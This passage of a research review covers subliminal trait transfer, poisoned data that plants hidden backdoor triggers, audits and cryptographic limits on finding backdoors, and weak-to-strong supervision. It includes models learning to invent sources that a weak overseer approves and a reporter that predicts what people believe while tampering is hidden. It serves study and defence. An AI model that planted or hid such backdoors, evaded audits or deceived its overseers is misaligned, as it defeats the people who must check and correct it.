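The effect also varies with the kind of trait. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested whether a teacher's bias towards one answer letter in multiple-choice questions would be passed on. It was in seven of eight models, but the shifts ranged from under 0.2 points to roughly 10.

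### Why it takes so much data

Most demonstrations use at least 10,000 examples. A small set of lists might contain too little information to identify the trait, or it might contain enough information but too much random noise. Chen and colleagues designed an experiment to test which explanation is correct.

They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B teachers a known steering vector and trained only a vector in each student, so they could measure directly how well the two matched. Some students trained on the numbers the teacher had written. Others trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token at each point in the same lists. In the earlier coin example, this is the difference between seeing tosses and being told the coin's exact bias.

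Students trained on full probabilities recovered the teacher's vector almost perfectly from a few hundred lists, while those trained on sampled numbers fell well short even after tens of thousands. A few hundred lists were therefore enough to identify the trait, and most of the extra data averaged out noise.

The puzzle was that both kinds of student took almost the same first step. The step pointed in a poor direction for both, because the matrix JᵀΛJ favours the parts of the teacher's vector that strongly affect the numbers. Further training corrects this. If λ is the strength with which one direction affects the numbers, the share of the teacher's vector recovered along it after k steps is

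1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

When ηλ is 0.1, a student recovers 88% in 20 steps. When it is 0.001, the student recovers 2% in 20 steps and needs about 2,000 steps to reach 86%.

Training long enough to recover the weak directions also amplifies the noise in them. With N sampled tokens, the variance of the error along a direction approaches 1/(Nλ), where λ measures how strongly the direction affects the numbers. A direction with a hundredth of the effect therefore needs a hundred times as much data for the same precision. With 500 lists, the average error fell for the first 100 steps and then grew. Each time the data doubled, the error kept falling for longer, up to 880 steps with 8,000 lists. New replies to the same 500 prompts helped as much as replies to new prompts, because both provide new samples of the teacher's choices.

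The researchers have not shown that the same explanation holds for students that train a LoRA addition, which are much more complex than a student that learns one vector. But Tang and colleagues found something similar when Pythia-160M students with LoRA additions learned from a teacher's full probabilities on ordinary text. Training repeatedly on a few hundred distinct texts gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did. The probabilities also covered animal names, though the texts mentioned none, and excluding those names from training sharply reduced the effect.

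Developers often train smaller models on a larger model's full probabilities. The original experiments used a large number of examples, but that gives these developers little protection against passing on the larger model's traits.

### Why a stronger reader misses it too

Evidence from number lists suggests that a more capable model would not notice what a weaker one missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 is more capable than Qwen2.5-7B, but lists that Haiku had approved still passed on a love of cats. In the experiment described earlier, GPT-5.4-mini also failed to name the animal behind Qwen's lists.

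Sharing the teacher's weights doesn't help a model detect a trait by reading the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* recounts Cloud's experiments, in which a model with hundreds or thousands of the examples in its prompt could not identify the trait it would have acquired by training on them. The same study compared a model's activations on steered teachers' lists with those on ordinary lists and found no trace of the animal the teachers had been steered toward. The gradients did show a trace, clearly in Gemma and less clearly in Llama. When the teacher had been instructed instead of steered, neither activations nor gradients revealed the animal. Even where the gradients did reveal it, the researchers doubt that they could have identified the animal without knowing the candidate vectors in advance.

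Transfer depends most on how much structure the student shares with the teacher. Long and Paulo found that the numbers that shift a preference differ between models, even between those trained by the same recipe but with different random starting weights or data order. Tang and colleagues measured how transfer changes as teacher and student share less. They counted transfer as successful if the student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student.

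| What the two Pythia-160M models share | Successful students | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain in the last row was usually tiny, but in one case it reached 61 points. For OLMo models, the median gain fell similarly, from 9.6 points when the teacher and student were identical to between 2.1 and 3.4 when they were different, though sharing starting weights mattered less. Tang's group also found that some versions of a model were good teachers but poor students, or the reverse, so shared structure is not the only factor.

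Traits can pass between unrelated models more easily when the data has meaning. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes using normal-looking text to pass positive feelings about subjects including Catholicism, New York City and Stalin between model families. Gisler and colleagues point out that associations with these subjects survived the filtering. A stronger reader has a better chance of detecting the signal in such text, because the signal is in the text's meaning.

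An overseer checking number lists gains more from access to the right model than from a more capable reader. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained student models on number lists, then used the students to interpret written requests for an image generator, which began to draw the favoured animal more often. They also developed a method that looks for the trait in a single trained student's weights, and it identified the trait of nearly every student, including traits that never appeared in the images. The method can reveal a preference after training, when the overseer has the weights, but it doesn't make the lists easier to read.

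## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Someone could also plant a trait in training data on purpose. This poisoned data often creates a backdoor, so the model shows the trait only when its input contains a trigger, such as a name or a phrase. A developer who tests the model without the trigger sees nothing unusual.

A developer can look for such an attack at three stages. Before training, they can search the dataset for bad examples. After training, they can inspect the finished model for a backdoor, but because they do not know what triggers it, they have to search a vast number of possible inputs. Once the model is in use, they can check each incoming request for a trigger, which avoids that search because they already have the input.

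### Poisoned examples that do nothing on their own

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean examples can make poisoned ones effective rather than diluting them. Earlier studies cited in the paper had found that clean data weakened an attack, limited it to inputs containing the trigger, or made no difference.

The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, to answer only in German, then had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 replies that contained only numbers as the poisoned examples. For the clean examples, the same model continued similar sequences without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. They then trained student models on one or both kinds of example and gave them ordinary prompts, such as a request for a short story.

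| Training data | German replies to Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | At most 4.0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 72.0% |
| 30,000 lists, 30% of them poisoned | 58.7% |
| 30,000 lists, all poisoned | 0% |

The students trained on mixtures did not answer in German when the prompt gave another name or none. Extra training time doesn't explain the result, since a student trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture required still gave no German replies. When the researchers deleted the names, including the trigger, from all the examples, German replies fell to 0% in each of nine settings, including some where the rate had been above 90%.

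In Gemma-3-4B, also from 2025, clean data raised the rate from 0% to as much as 98.7%. Gemma could also learn from poisoned lists alone, given about 50,000 or more. These experiments add to the evidence that LoRA isn't the cause of subliminal learning. Gemma students learned the backdoor with LoRA additions of every rank from 1 to 64. They also learned it when the researchers trained all the weights, although the German replies later disappeared in six of those nine runs.

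The effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poison was 600 requests from Michael to name a bird, each answered with an obsolete name from an 1838 book. Training on these alone led Qwen3-8B to write like someone from the nineteenth century in 8.1% of its replies to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names from the same book that are still in use, the figure rose to 71.9%. A language model judged the replies, and the researchers found it lenient.

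A small image classifier behaved in a similar way. Its training data included 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. When the researchers added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5%, while adding the same number of correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered it to 6.2%. The increase therefore came from the contrast between images of the same digits with and without the patch, not from the amount of data.

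### Why the contrast matters

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Every poisoned example combines a task (continuing a list) with a trigger (Michael), so a student can fit the examples by tying the trait to either one. Let T be the share of the trait that it ties to the task and L the share that it ties to the trigger. Leaving out random noise, training minimises

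P(1 − T − L)² + (a + qC)T² + cL²

where P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples.

- The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. It is zero when the two shares add up to 1.
- The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists a change in the student's response to the task and to the trigger. The task is a much more prominent part of the prompt than a name, so a is much smaller than c.
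- The term qC is there because a student that ties the trait to the task makes an error on every clean example. The number q runs from 0, for unrelated clean data, to 1, for the same task without the trigger.

The researchers use illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c. With only poisoned examples, tying the whole trait to the task carries a penalty of 50, and tying it to the trigger carries a penalty of 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples, the solution with the lowest total penalty ties about 96% of the trait to the task and 3% to the trigger. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve continuing number lists, so the part tied to the task never shows there. After 100,000 clean examples with q = 1, the penalty for tying the trait to the task rises to 100,050, which makes the trigger the lower-penalty choice.

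Solving for L gives

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples (q = 1) | L |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.06 |

The last row matches a separate finding that Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones before it learned anything. But L is a share of the trait, not a percentage of German replies, so the similarity between 0.76 and 72% is a coincidence.

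The formula implies that poisoned data alone never works, which is false for Gemma. It also puts the peak for a fixed total at √q/(1 + √q), or 50% poisoned when q is 1. A peak at 30% would require q to be about 0.18, which seems low for clean lists from the same task. The researchers call their model a simplified hypothesis.

An instruction to answer in German shifts Qwen3-8B's activations at one late layer by 736 units. In a student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, activations shifted 100 units in that direction when the prompt mentioned Michael and 51 when it gave another name, but the student still answered in English. In a student trained on the mixture, they shifted 600 units when the prompt mentioned Michael. An overseer with access to activations might therefore find a faint trace of the trait before it appears in the student's behaviour, but only if it knew to look for German.

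### Why checking a batch by itself can fail

A developer who bought the 5,000 poisoned lists from a supplier would find nothing wrong by reading them. A trial model fine-tuned on them would still answer in English, even when questioned under the name Michael. The backdoor appears only when the developer adds its own harmless lists. Nobody can tell whether the batch is safe by examining it alone, because that depends on what the developer mixes it with.

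The attack works only if the clean data resembles the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the German replies disappeared. Replacing only half reduced the rate of German replies from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on where the answers came from. Large training sets cover many tasks, so an attacker who imitates a common one can expect the developer's data to include similar clean examples.

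A hidden trigger could also arise without an attacker. Developers sometimes train one model on the outputs of several specialised models. If the medical specialist had an unwanted trait, medical questions could act as the trigger and the other specialists' outputs as the clean data. The new model might then show the trait only on medical questions, and tests on other subjects would miss it.

Inoculation prompting, a safety technique, can have the same effect. Developers who train a model on examples of bad behaviour add an instruction that asks for it, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction and behaves well otherwise. Clarke's group trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on a grading test, all with such an instruction. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the model without this training.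 When only 20% of the examples showed cheating with the instruction and the rest were ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate was 15.7% under the instruction and 4.5% under the ordinary prompt.

Filtering can fail even when the filter has an exact description of what to look for, as Draganov, Dur and colleagues found in *Phantom Transfer* (2026).

A trial on the full mixture would be a better test than a trial on the batch, but more expensive. Even that trial would reveal the German backdoor only if someone happened to write to the model as Michael. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that mark where examples came from, such as templates or tags, before combining data from different sources. They haven't tested this, and it would help only if the trigger was one of those features.

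### Auditing a finished model

An auditor who examines a finished model has to work out which inputs to try. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents an audit for task-level poisoning, in which the trigger is a type of task instead of a word or phrase. For example, a poisoned model might mention Guatemala whenever someone asks for a short poem.

The auditor needs to be able to query both the fine-tuned model and its base model, and needs a list of candidate tasks, of which there were 141 in the study. Weights and training data are unnecessary. The audit has four steps:

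1. The base model continues a set of prompts for each task, by up to 64 tokens per prompt. Both models then read the same text, and the auditor records the probabilities that each gives to the next token at every position.
2. The auditor measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, averages this over each task, and keeps the three tasks with the largest difference.
3. Both models write 90 replies on each of those three tasks.
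4. The auditor looks for a string of one to six words that recurs in the fine-tuned model's replies and never appears in the base model's. If such a string appears in at least 60% of the replies on any task, the auditor flags the model and names the task.

The last two steps are necessary because harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's probabilities, sometimes by more than the poison does.

The researchers poisoned 108 copies of each of two older open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained each copy on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones.

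| Number of models out of 108 | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned task among the top three | 73 | 81 |
| Flagged when the auditor knew the task | 64 | 68 |
| Flagged, with the right task named, by the full audit | 56 | 61 |

Many of the attacks the audit missed had barely worked. In 53 of the Llama models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of replies on the poisoned task, and the audit identified the poisoned task in 45 of them. It also flagged one of 30 clean models.

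The auditor's ability to pick the right task out of 141 is more impressive than its high success rate against strong attacks. That rate is partly a result of the researchers using the same 60% threshold to define a successful attack and to trigger the alarm. Once the auditor has the right task, a new word that appears often enough for the attack to succeed also appears often enough to trigger the alarm.

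The audit was less accurate when the researchers skipped the shortlist and examined the replies on all 141 tasks. They flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned Llama models. With so many tasks, some harmless phrase is likely to recur by chance in the replies to at least one of them.

The comparison with the base model was just as important. Without it, the auditor caught 107 of the 108 poisoned models when given the task, but also raised 96 false alarms in 430 checks of clean models. Even with the comparison, the audit missed two of the three successful attacks that planted the word "Birds" in verses, because the base model also wrote about birds. An attacker can also spread the content over several words, so that no single one recurs often enough to be detected.

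Access to the models' internal activations didn't help much. Comparing them with the base model's activations put the poisoned task in the top three for at most 29 of the 108 Llama models, while using the probabilities did so for 73. Adding clean fine-tuned models as a further reference raised this to all 108, but an auditor would rarely have such models. Even then, the method gave a high rank to a task that a clean model had merely been trained on.

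The audit also depends on having the poisoned task on its list. When the researchers removed that task, they classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. The audit was less accurate when the training data was more varied. In a test on 12 poisoned models, it named the right task for 8 when the ordinary examples came from 20 tasks, but for at most 2 when they came from 40 or 100. A shortlist of ten tasks brought the number back to 8, but generating the replies took 3.3 times as much compute. Commercial models train on far more tasks than these tests used.

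An existing tool that tries to reconstruct trigger phrases flagged none of the 18 task-poisoned models the researchers ran it on, but it flagged two of four models that had an actual trigger phrase.

### Backdoors that no efficient examiner can find

Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who can only add training examples. A supplier who trains the whole model has more options, including the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

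Their first theorem is about an examiner who can only submit inputs. Nobody without the supplier's secret key can find a single input on which the altered model and the original disagree, even by querying both models. Someone with the key can slightly change any input to get the decision they want. In the bank example, changing the last digits of the requested amount would get a loan approved.

The second theorem applies when the examiner has the complete model. It covers two simple kinds of model, both built on randomly chosen features of the input. For both kinds, a backdoored model is computationally indistinguishable from an honestly trained one. The supplier leaves the training data untouched, so inspecting the data would not reveal the backdoor either.

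The theorems prove that undetectable backdoors can exist, but they do not show that the backdoors people actually plant are undetectable. Sun and colleagues found many of theirs with simple word counts, and Goldwasser's group expected poisoned data to leave traces that existing statistical defences would probably find. The theorems do rule out a general test that could certify any model from an untrusted supplier as free of backdoors. A bank also cannot assume that a little further training would remove a backdoor, because Goldwasser's group proved that the kind in their first theorem can survive it.

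### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

These theorems leave the examiner to search for a trigger. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) asked whether defence becomes easier when the trigger is already at hand. They define a game about models that answer yes or no:

1. An attacker who knows the defender's method chooses how likely each input is, and picks an original model from an agreed class of models.
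2. Chance draws the trigger from the inputs, according to those probabilities.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored model from the same class. It must disagree with the original on the trigger, but the two may disagree on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall. This fraction is the backdoor frequency.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original model with a fresh random input or the backdoored model with the trigger.
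5. The defender, who has a complete description of the model, says which of the two it is.

A class is defendable if some method wins this game with high probability against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time.

The trigger must be random because an attacker who chose it could easily win. Imagine 1,000 equally likely loan applications and a class of models that each approve exactly one of them. The attacker picks an original model at random, makes the application it approves the trigger, and picks a backdoored model that approves a different one. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender almost always sees a model that approves one random application, together with another application that it rejects, so the two cases look almost identical.

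If the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has fixed the original model, it is almost always an application that the original rejects and the backdoored model must approve. The defender can therefore report a backdoor whenever the model approves the application the defender was given, and this is wrong only about once in 1,000 games. A real attacker can often choose the trigger, so the positive results cover only methods of planting backdoors that would work for almost any trigger.

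How rare a backdoor must be for the defender to win depends on how flexible the class of models is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, suppose each model approves a loan if the applicant's income is above some cut-off. Some cut-offs approve a given applicant and others reject them, but no cut-off approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer, so the VC dimension is 1.

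Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". A near-certain win therefore requires ε to be well below 1/VC dimension. If the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor frequency is 1 in 10,000, their product is 0.01 and the probability of failure is of the order of 1%. If the frequency is 1 in 100, the product is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing better than guessing.

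To win, the defender collects a sample of the suspect model's answers on random inputs and uses it to predict how a typical model of the class would answer the input being checked. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and flags the input if the vote disagrees with the model's actual answer.

Each sample must be small enough to usually miss the inputs affected by the backdoor, but large enough to learn from. If the backdoor affects 1 in 10,000 inputs, a sample of 2,000 contains 0.2 affected inputs on average. If it affects 1 in 100, the defender can use only about 20 answers, too few to learn a class with a VC dimension of 100. Even in the favourable case, the proof only bounds the risk of failure at about 15%, so the 1% figure illustrates how the risk scales and is not a guarantee.

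If the trigger occurs on 1 in 100 inputs, the attacker can also make defence impossible. Suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. The attacker chooses a pattern at random, then flips the answer on the trigger. The result is also a random pattern, so the defender has no evidence of the flip.

The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights, this theorem would guarantee protection only against extremely rare backdoors.

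### When defence is fast enough to use

The defender's prediction method can take an impractically long time. But some classes of models are efficiently learnable, which means that, given random examples from any model in the class, a fast program will probably find a model that almost always gives the same output. Christiano and colleagues proved that these classes are also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the fast program to make the predictions.

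The reverse is not true. The researchers describe a class of models whose answers look random, so no fast program can learn them. Any two models in the class disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore has no backdoored model that rarely differs from the original, and the defender wins by always accepting. The researchers admit the example is contrived, and their proof lets every program consult a shared table of random answers.

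Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an end point that gives the answer. Suppose every input is a string of random bits and the tree has 1,000 end points. An input reaches a given end point 20 questions deep about once in a million times, so the chance of reaching any end point that deep is at most about 0.1%. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually needs many questions to single them out. The defender can count the questions the tree asks about an input and flag the input if there are too many.

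Christiano and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all programs of reasonable size. Even with the program's complete code and the trigger itself, an efficient defender does no better than chance. A defender with unlimited time would almost always succeed, because the backdoor affects only an extremely small fraction of inputs.

The attacker does this by scrambling the program so that its code reveals nothing about how it works. A language model that learned a backdoor from poisoned examples has not been scrambled this way, and nobody has proved whether such models are efficiently defendable.

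### The cryptographic assumptions

The impossibility results rest on several unproved assumptions.

| What is impossible | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Finding the backdoor by submitting inputs | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Finding it in the complete model, for the first kind of model | A problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard |
| Finding it in the complete model, for the second kind | A problem called Sparse PCA is hard |
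| Efficient defence for all programs of reasonable size | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

Continuous Learning With Errors is hard if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. The argument that Sparse PCA is hard depends on the hardness of the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Christiano's attacker uses a scrambling method called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, no efficient test can tell their scrambled versions apart.

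None of these assumptions is the exponential time hypothesis, so its refutation in October 2026 does not affect the results. The new algorithm for 3-SAT is also only slightly faster than exponential. According to the blog Computational Complexity, its running time for n variables is 2 to the power n log log n/√(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. If we ignore that factor and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent is about 3% less than n when n is a million.

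Known methods of obfuscation rely on the assumption that some problems resist attacks that take time 2^(nᵟ), for some small positive δ. This is stronger than the usual assumption that no polynomial-time attack exists. The new algorithm takes longer than 2^(nᵟ) for every δ below 1, and it solves 3-SAT, not the problems in the table.

The refutation does remove one argument for these assumptions, though one-way functions may still exist. *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* set out conditions under which the exponential time hypothesis would have implied that such functions exist, at least in a weaker form.

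In November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm that greatly speeds up attacks on certain lattices with extra algebraic structure, at least for very large problems. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no faster attack on mainstream systems that use lattices without that structure, and some of its other results strengthen the case for those systems. The new attack does not undermine Goldwasser's theorem about complete models, because the lattice problems behind it do not require the extra structure.

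## What a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's mistakes

Training data can contain a harmful pattern that no attacker put there, because the overseer who labels the data may keep making the same mistake. For example, an overseer might approve every answer that cites a source without checking that the source exists. A model trained on those labels can learn to invent sources, and the overseer will go on approving its answers.

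In weak-to-strong supervision, a more capable student trains on labels from a less capable supervisor. Researchers usually use a small model as the supervisor, standing in for people who may one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do. They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score the student would reach by training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 80%, the student has recovered 20 of the 30 points, so its PGR is two thirds. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

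### From the first experiments to research agents

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced this measure at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely.

| Task | PGR after plain training on the supervisor's labels |
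|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

The last row matters most for practice, because developers train assistants to produce replies that such a preference model scores highly.

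Burns and colleagues then rewarded students for staying confident in their own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Training a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one, helped in chess, but no method worked in every setting.

More recent methods estimate which labels to trust. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's activations whether the supervisor's answer was correct. They trained it on questions with known answers, then used it to select the most trustworthy labels on other datasets. One experiment used OLMo 2, an open model family from 2024, with a 1B-parameter supervisor that scored 43.1% on general knowledge questions.

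| Training of the 13B student | Accuracy | PGR | Share of the possible training gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0.81 | 0% |
| Randomly chosen labels from the supervisor | 74.7% | 0.83 | 12% |
| Most trusted labels from the supervisor | 80.9% | 0.99 | 96% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 1 | 100% |

The untrained student would already have a PGR of 0.81, because it knew far more than its supervisor. A high PGR can therefore be weak evidence that the training helped. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring gains relative to the untrained student, as in the last column, and by that measure the filter made a large difference. But the filter needs correct answers to similar questions, and it worked less well when the task format changed. It also reads the supervisor's activations, which nobody can do with a human supervisor.

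AI research agents have found the highest-scoring methods so far. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise the PGR for a pair of small open models, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat from 2024 supervising Qwen3-4B-Base from 2025. The Qwen models had to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

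One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's activations for a direction that separated better replies from worse ones. It used the supervisor's labels to decide which end of the direction meant "better", and gave more weight to labels that agreed with the direction. It then adjusted the student to give consistent answers regardless of the order of the two replies. A method like this depends heavily on information already in the student, and uses the supervisor partly to specify the task.

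The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the score each time, so some of the 0.97 probably reflects tuning to the test. Results on other tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The runner-up scored 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code, where the student's own untrained judgements were poorer. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

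### When agreement rewards the wrong student

Suppose a supervisor marks answers as right or wrong and is mistaken in 20% of cases. Half of the mistakes are random. The other half are systematic, because 10% of all answers cite an invented source and are wrong, and the supervisor approves every one of them.

A truthful student, which marks everything correctly, agrees with the supervisor only when the supervisor is right, which is 80% of the time. Another student learns to approve answers with invented sources, as the supervisor does, and marks everything else correctly. This student is right less often (90% of the time) but agrees with the supervisor more often (also 90%), because it shares the supervisor's systematic mistakes.

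| Student | Correct | Agrees with the supervisor | PGR if the ceiling is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 100% | 80% | 1 |
| Learned the rule | 90% | 90% | 0.5 |

Training that rewards agreement with the supervisor favors the student that learned the rule. That student also beats its supervisor by 10 points, so a positive PGR doesn't show that a student has avoided the supervisor's systematic errors. Testing the student on new cases won't reveal those errors if the same supervisor grades the answers.

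More data makes the problem worse. Among 1,000 labels, about 100 concern answers with invented sources, and all of them support the rule. But of the other 900, about 800 are right and 100 are wrong at random, so a student that looks for a general rule will tend to learn the right one from them.

Burns and colleagues saw this difference when they compared labels of equal accuracy. Students became much more accurate than the labels when correct labels were flipped at random, but barely improved on them when the supervisor's judgements were easy for the student to predict. In an extreme test, they added the supervisor's verdict to each question, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Rewarding the student's confidence in its own predictions gave a PGR of only 0.046 in this test, compared with about 0.8 on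 the original tasks.

Their ordinary students copied some errors too. Agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the two share mistakes. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, before it had seen all the data once. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added 15 points to the PGR, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found a similar pattern in a mathematical model of small image networks. With plenty of data, the student corrected the supervisor's labels early on, but further training could undo some of the gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes from its error bounds that students should not be trained too long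 on weak labels.

### Why a student that can fit every mistake gains nothing

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a guarantee for tasks where the answer is a number, such as a price. Let t be the true answers, w the supervisor's and s the student's, and let E stand for the average over all inputs. Then

E[(s − t)²] ≤ E[(w − t)²] − E[(s − w)²]

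In words, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus their disagreement. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The set of functions the student can learn is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. This holds if training changes only a model's last linear layer.
- The true function is in that set.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor's answers, as measured by average squared difference.

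The proof treats s as the point in the set nearest to w.

1. Because the set is convex, the student could move a small fraction λ of the way from s towards t and stay inside it.
2. That cannot bring it closer to w, so E[(w − s − λ(t − s))²] ≥ E[(w − s)²].
3. Expanding the left side, dividing by λ and letting λ shrink to zero gives E[(w − s)(t − s)] ≤ 0.
4. The supervisor's error E[(w − t)²] equals E[(w − s)²] + E[(t − s)²] − 2E[(w − s)(t − s)]. The last term only adds to the total, so the supervisor's error is at least the disagreement plus the student's error.

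Suppose two houses of 100 and 200 square metres are worth $100,000 and $200,000, and the supervisor values both at $200,000. In units of $100,000, the supervisor's average squared error is 0.5. A student that can learn only a price per square metre fits the supervisor's valuations best with a price of $1,200, so it values the houses at $120,000 and $240,000. Its average squared disagreement with the supervisor is 0.4, and its average squared error is 0.1, which is exactly the limit in the theorem.

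If the student can also learn a fixed starting price, it can match the supervisor perfectly by setting the starting price to $200,000 and the price per square metre to zero. The disagreement is then 0, and the student's error is 0.5, the same as the supervisor's. The restricted student did better because it could not represent most of the supervisor's mistake.

A more accurate supervisor can produce a worse student. If another supervisor overvalues every house by 40%, its error is 0.4, lower than the first supervisor's 0.5. But a student that learns only a price per square metre can copy this mistake in full, so its error is 0.4 instead of 0.1. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) develops this point for students that fit labels in the same way. These students inherit only the part of a supervisor's error that they can represent, and using raw errors to decide how much to rely on each of several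 supervisors can give results arbitrarily far from the best.

Large disagreement is a good sign only under the theorem's assumptions, since a student can also disagree because it is wrong. Charikar and colleagues proved a looser version, with correction terms, for students that see limited data or cannot represent the truth exactly. These terms can matter: on one set of molecular measurements, the student's error was 1.07, above the simple formula's limit of 0.90. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification. If the student's set is not convex, the paper's guarantee covers a weighted average of several students and has an extra error term, which vanishes as the number of students grows.

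Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though a language model with billions of adjustable weights could in principle fit almost any mistake. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of other models when fine-tuning data is limited. This difficulty may be what protects the student, which would lose that protection if the supervisor's mistakes were easier to learn.

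### Reporting the truth or predicting what the overseer believes

The most general systematic error is the overseer's whole view of the world, including everything the overseer fails to notice. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes what a model might learn from such an overseer, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after a given series of actions. People approve plans that lead to a video of a safe diamond. But a plan could produce that video by letting a thief take the diamond and feeding the camera a false picture.

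The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering to predict the false picture. The researchers imagine adding a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. This training could produce a direct translator, which puts what the predictor represents into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the video.

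| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| An obvious theft | No diamond | No | No |
| A theft hidden by a false picture | A diamond | No | Yes |

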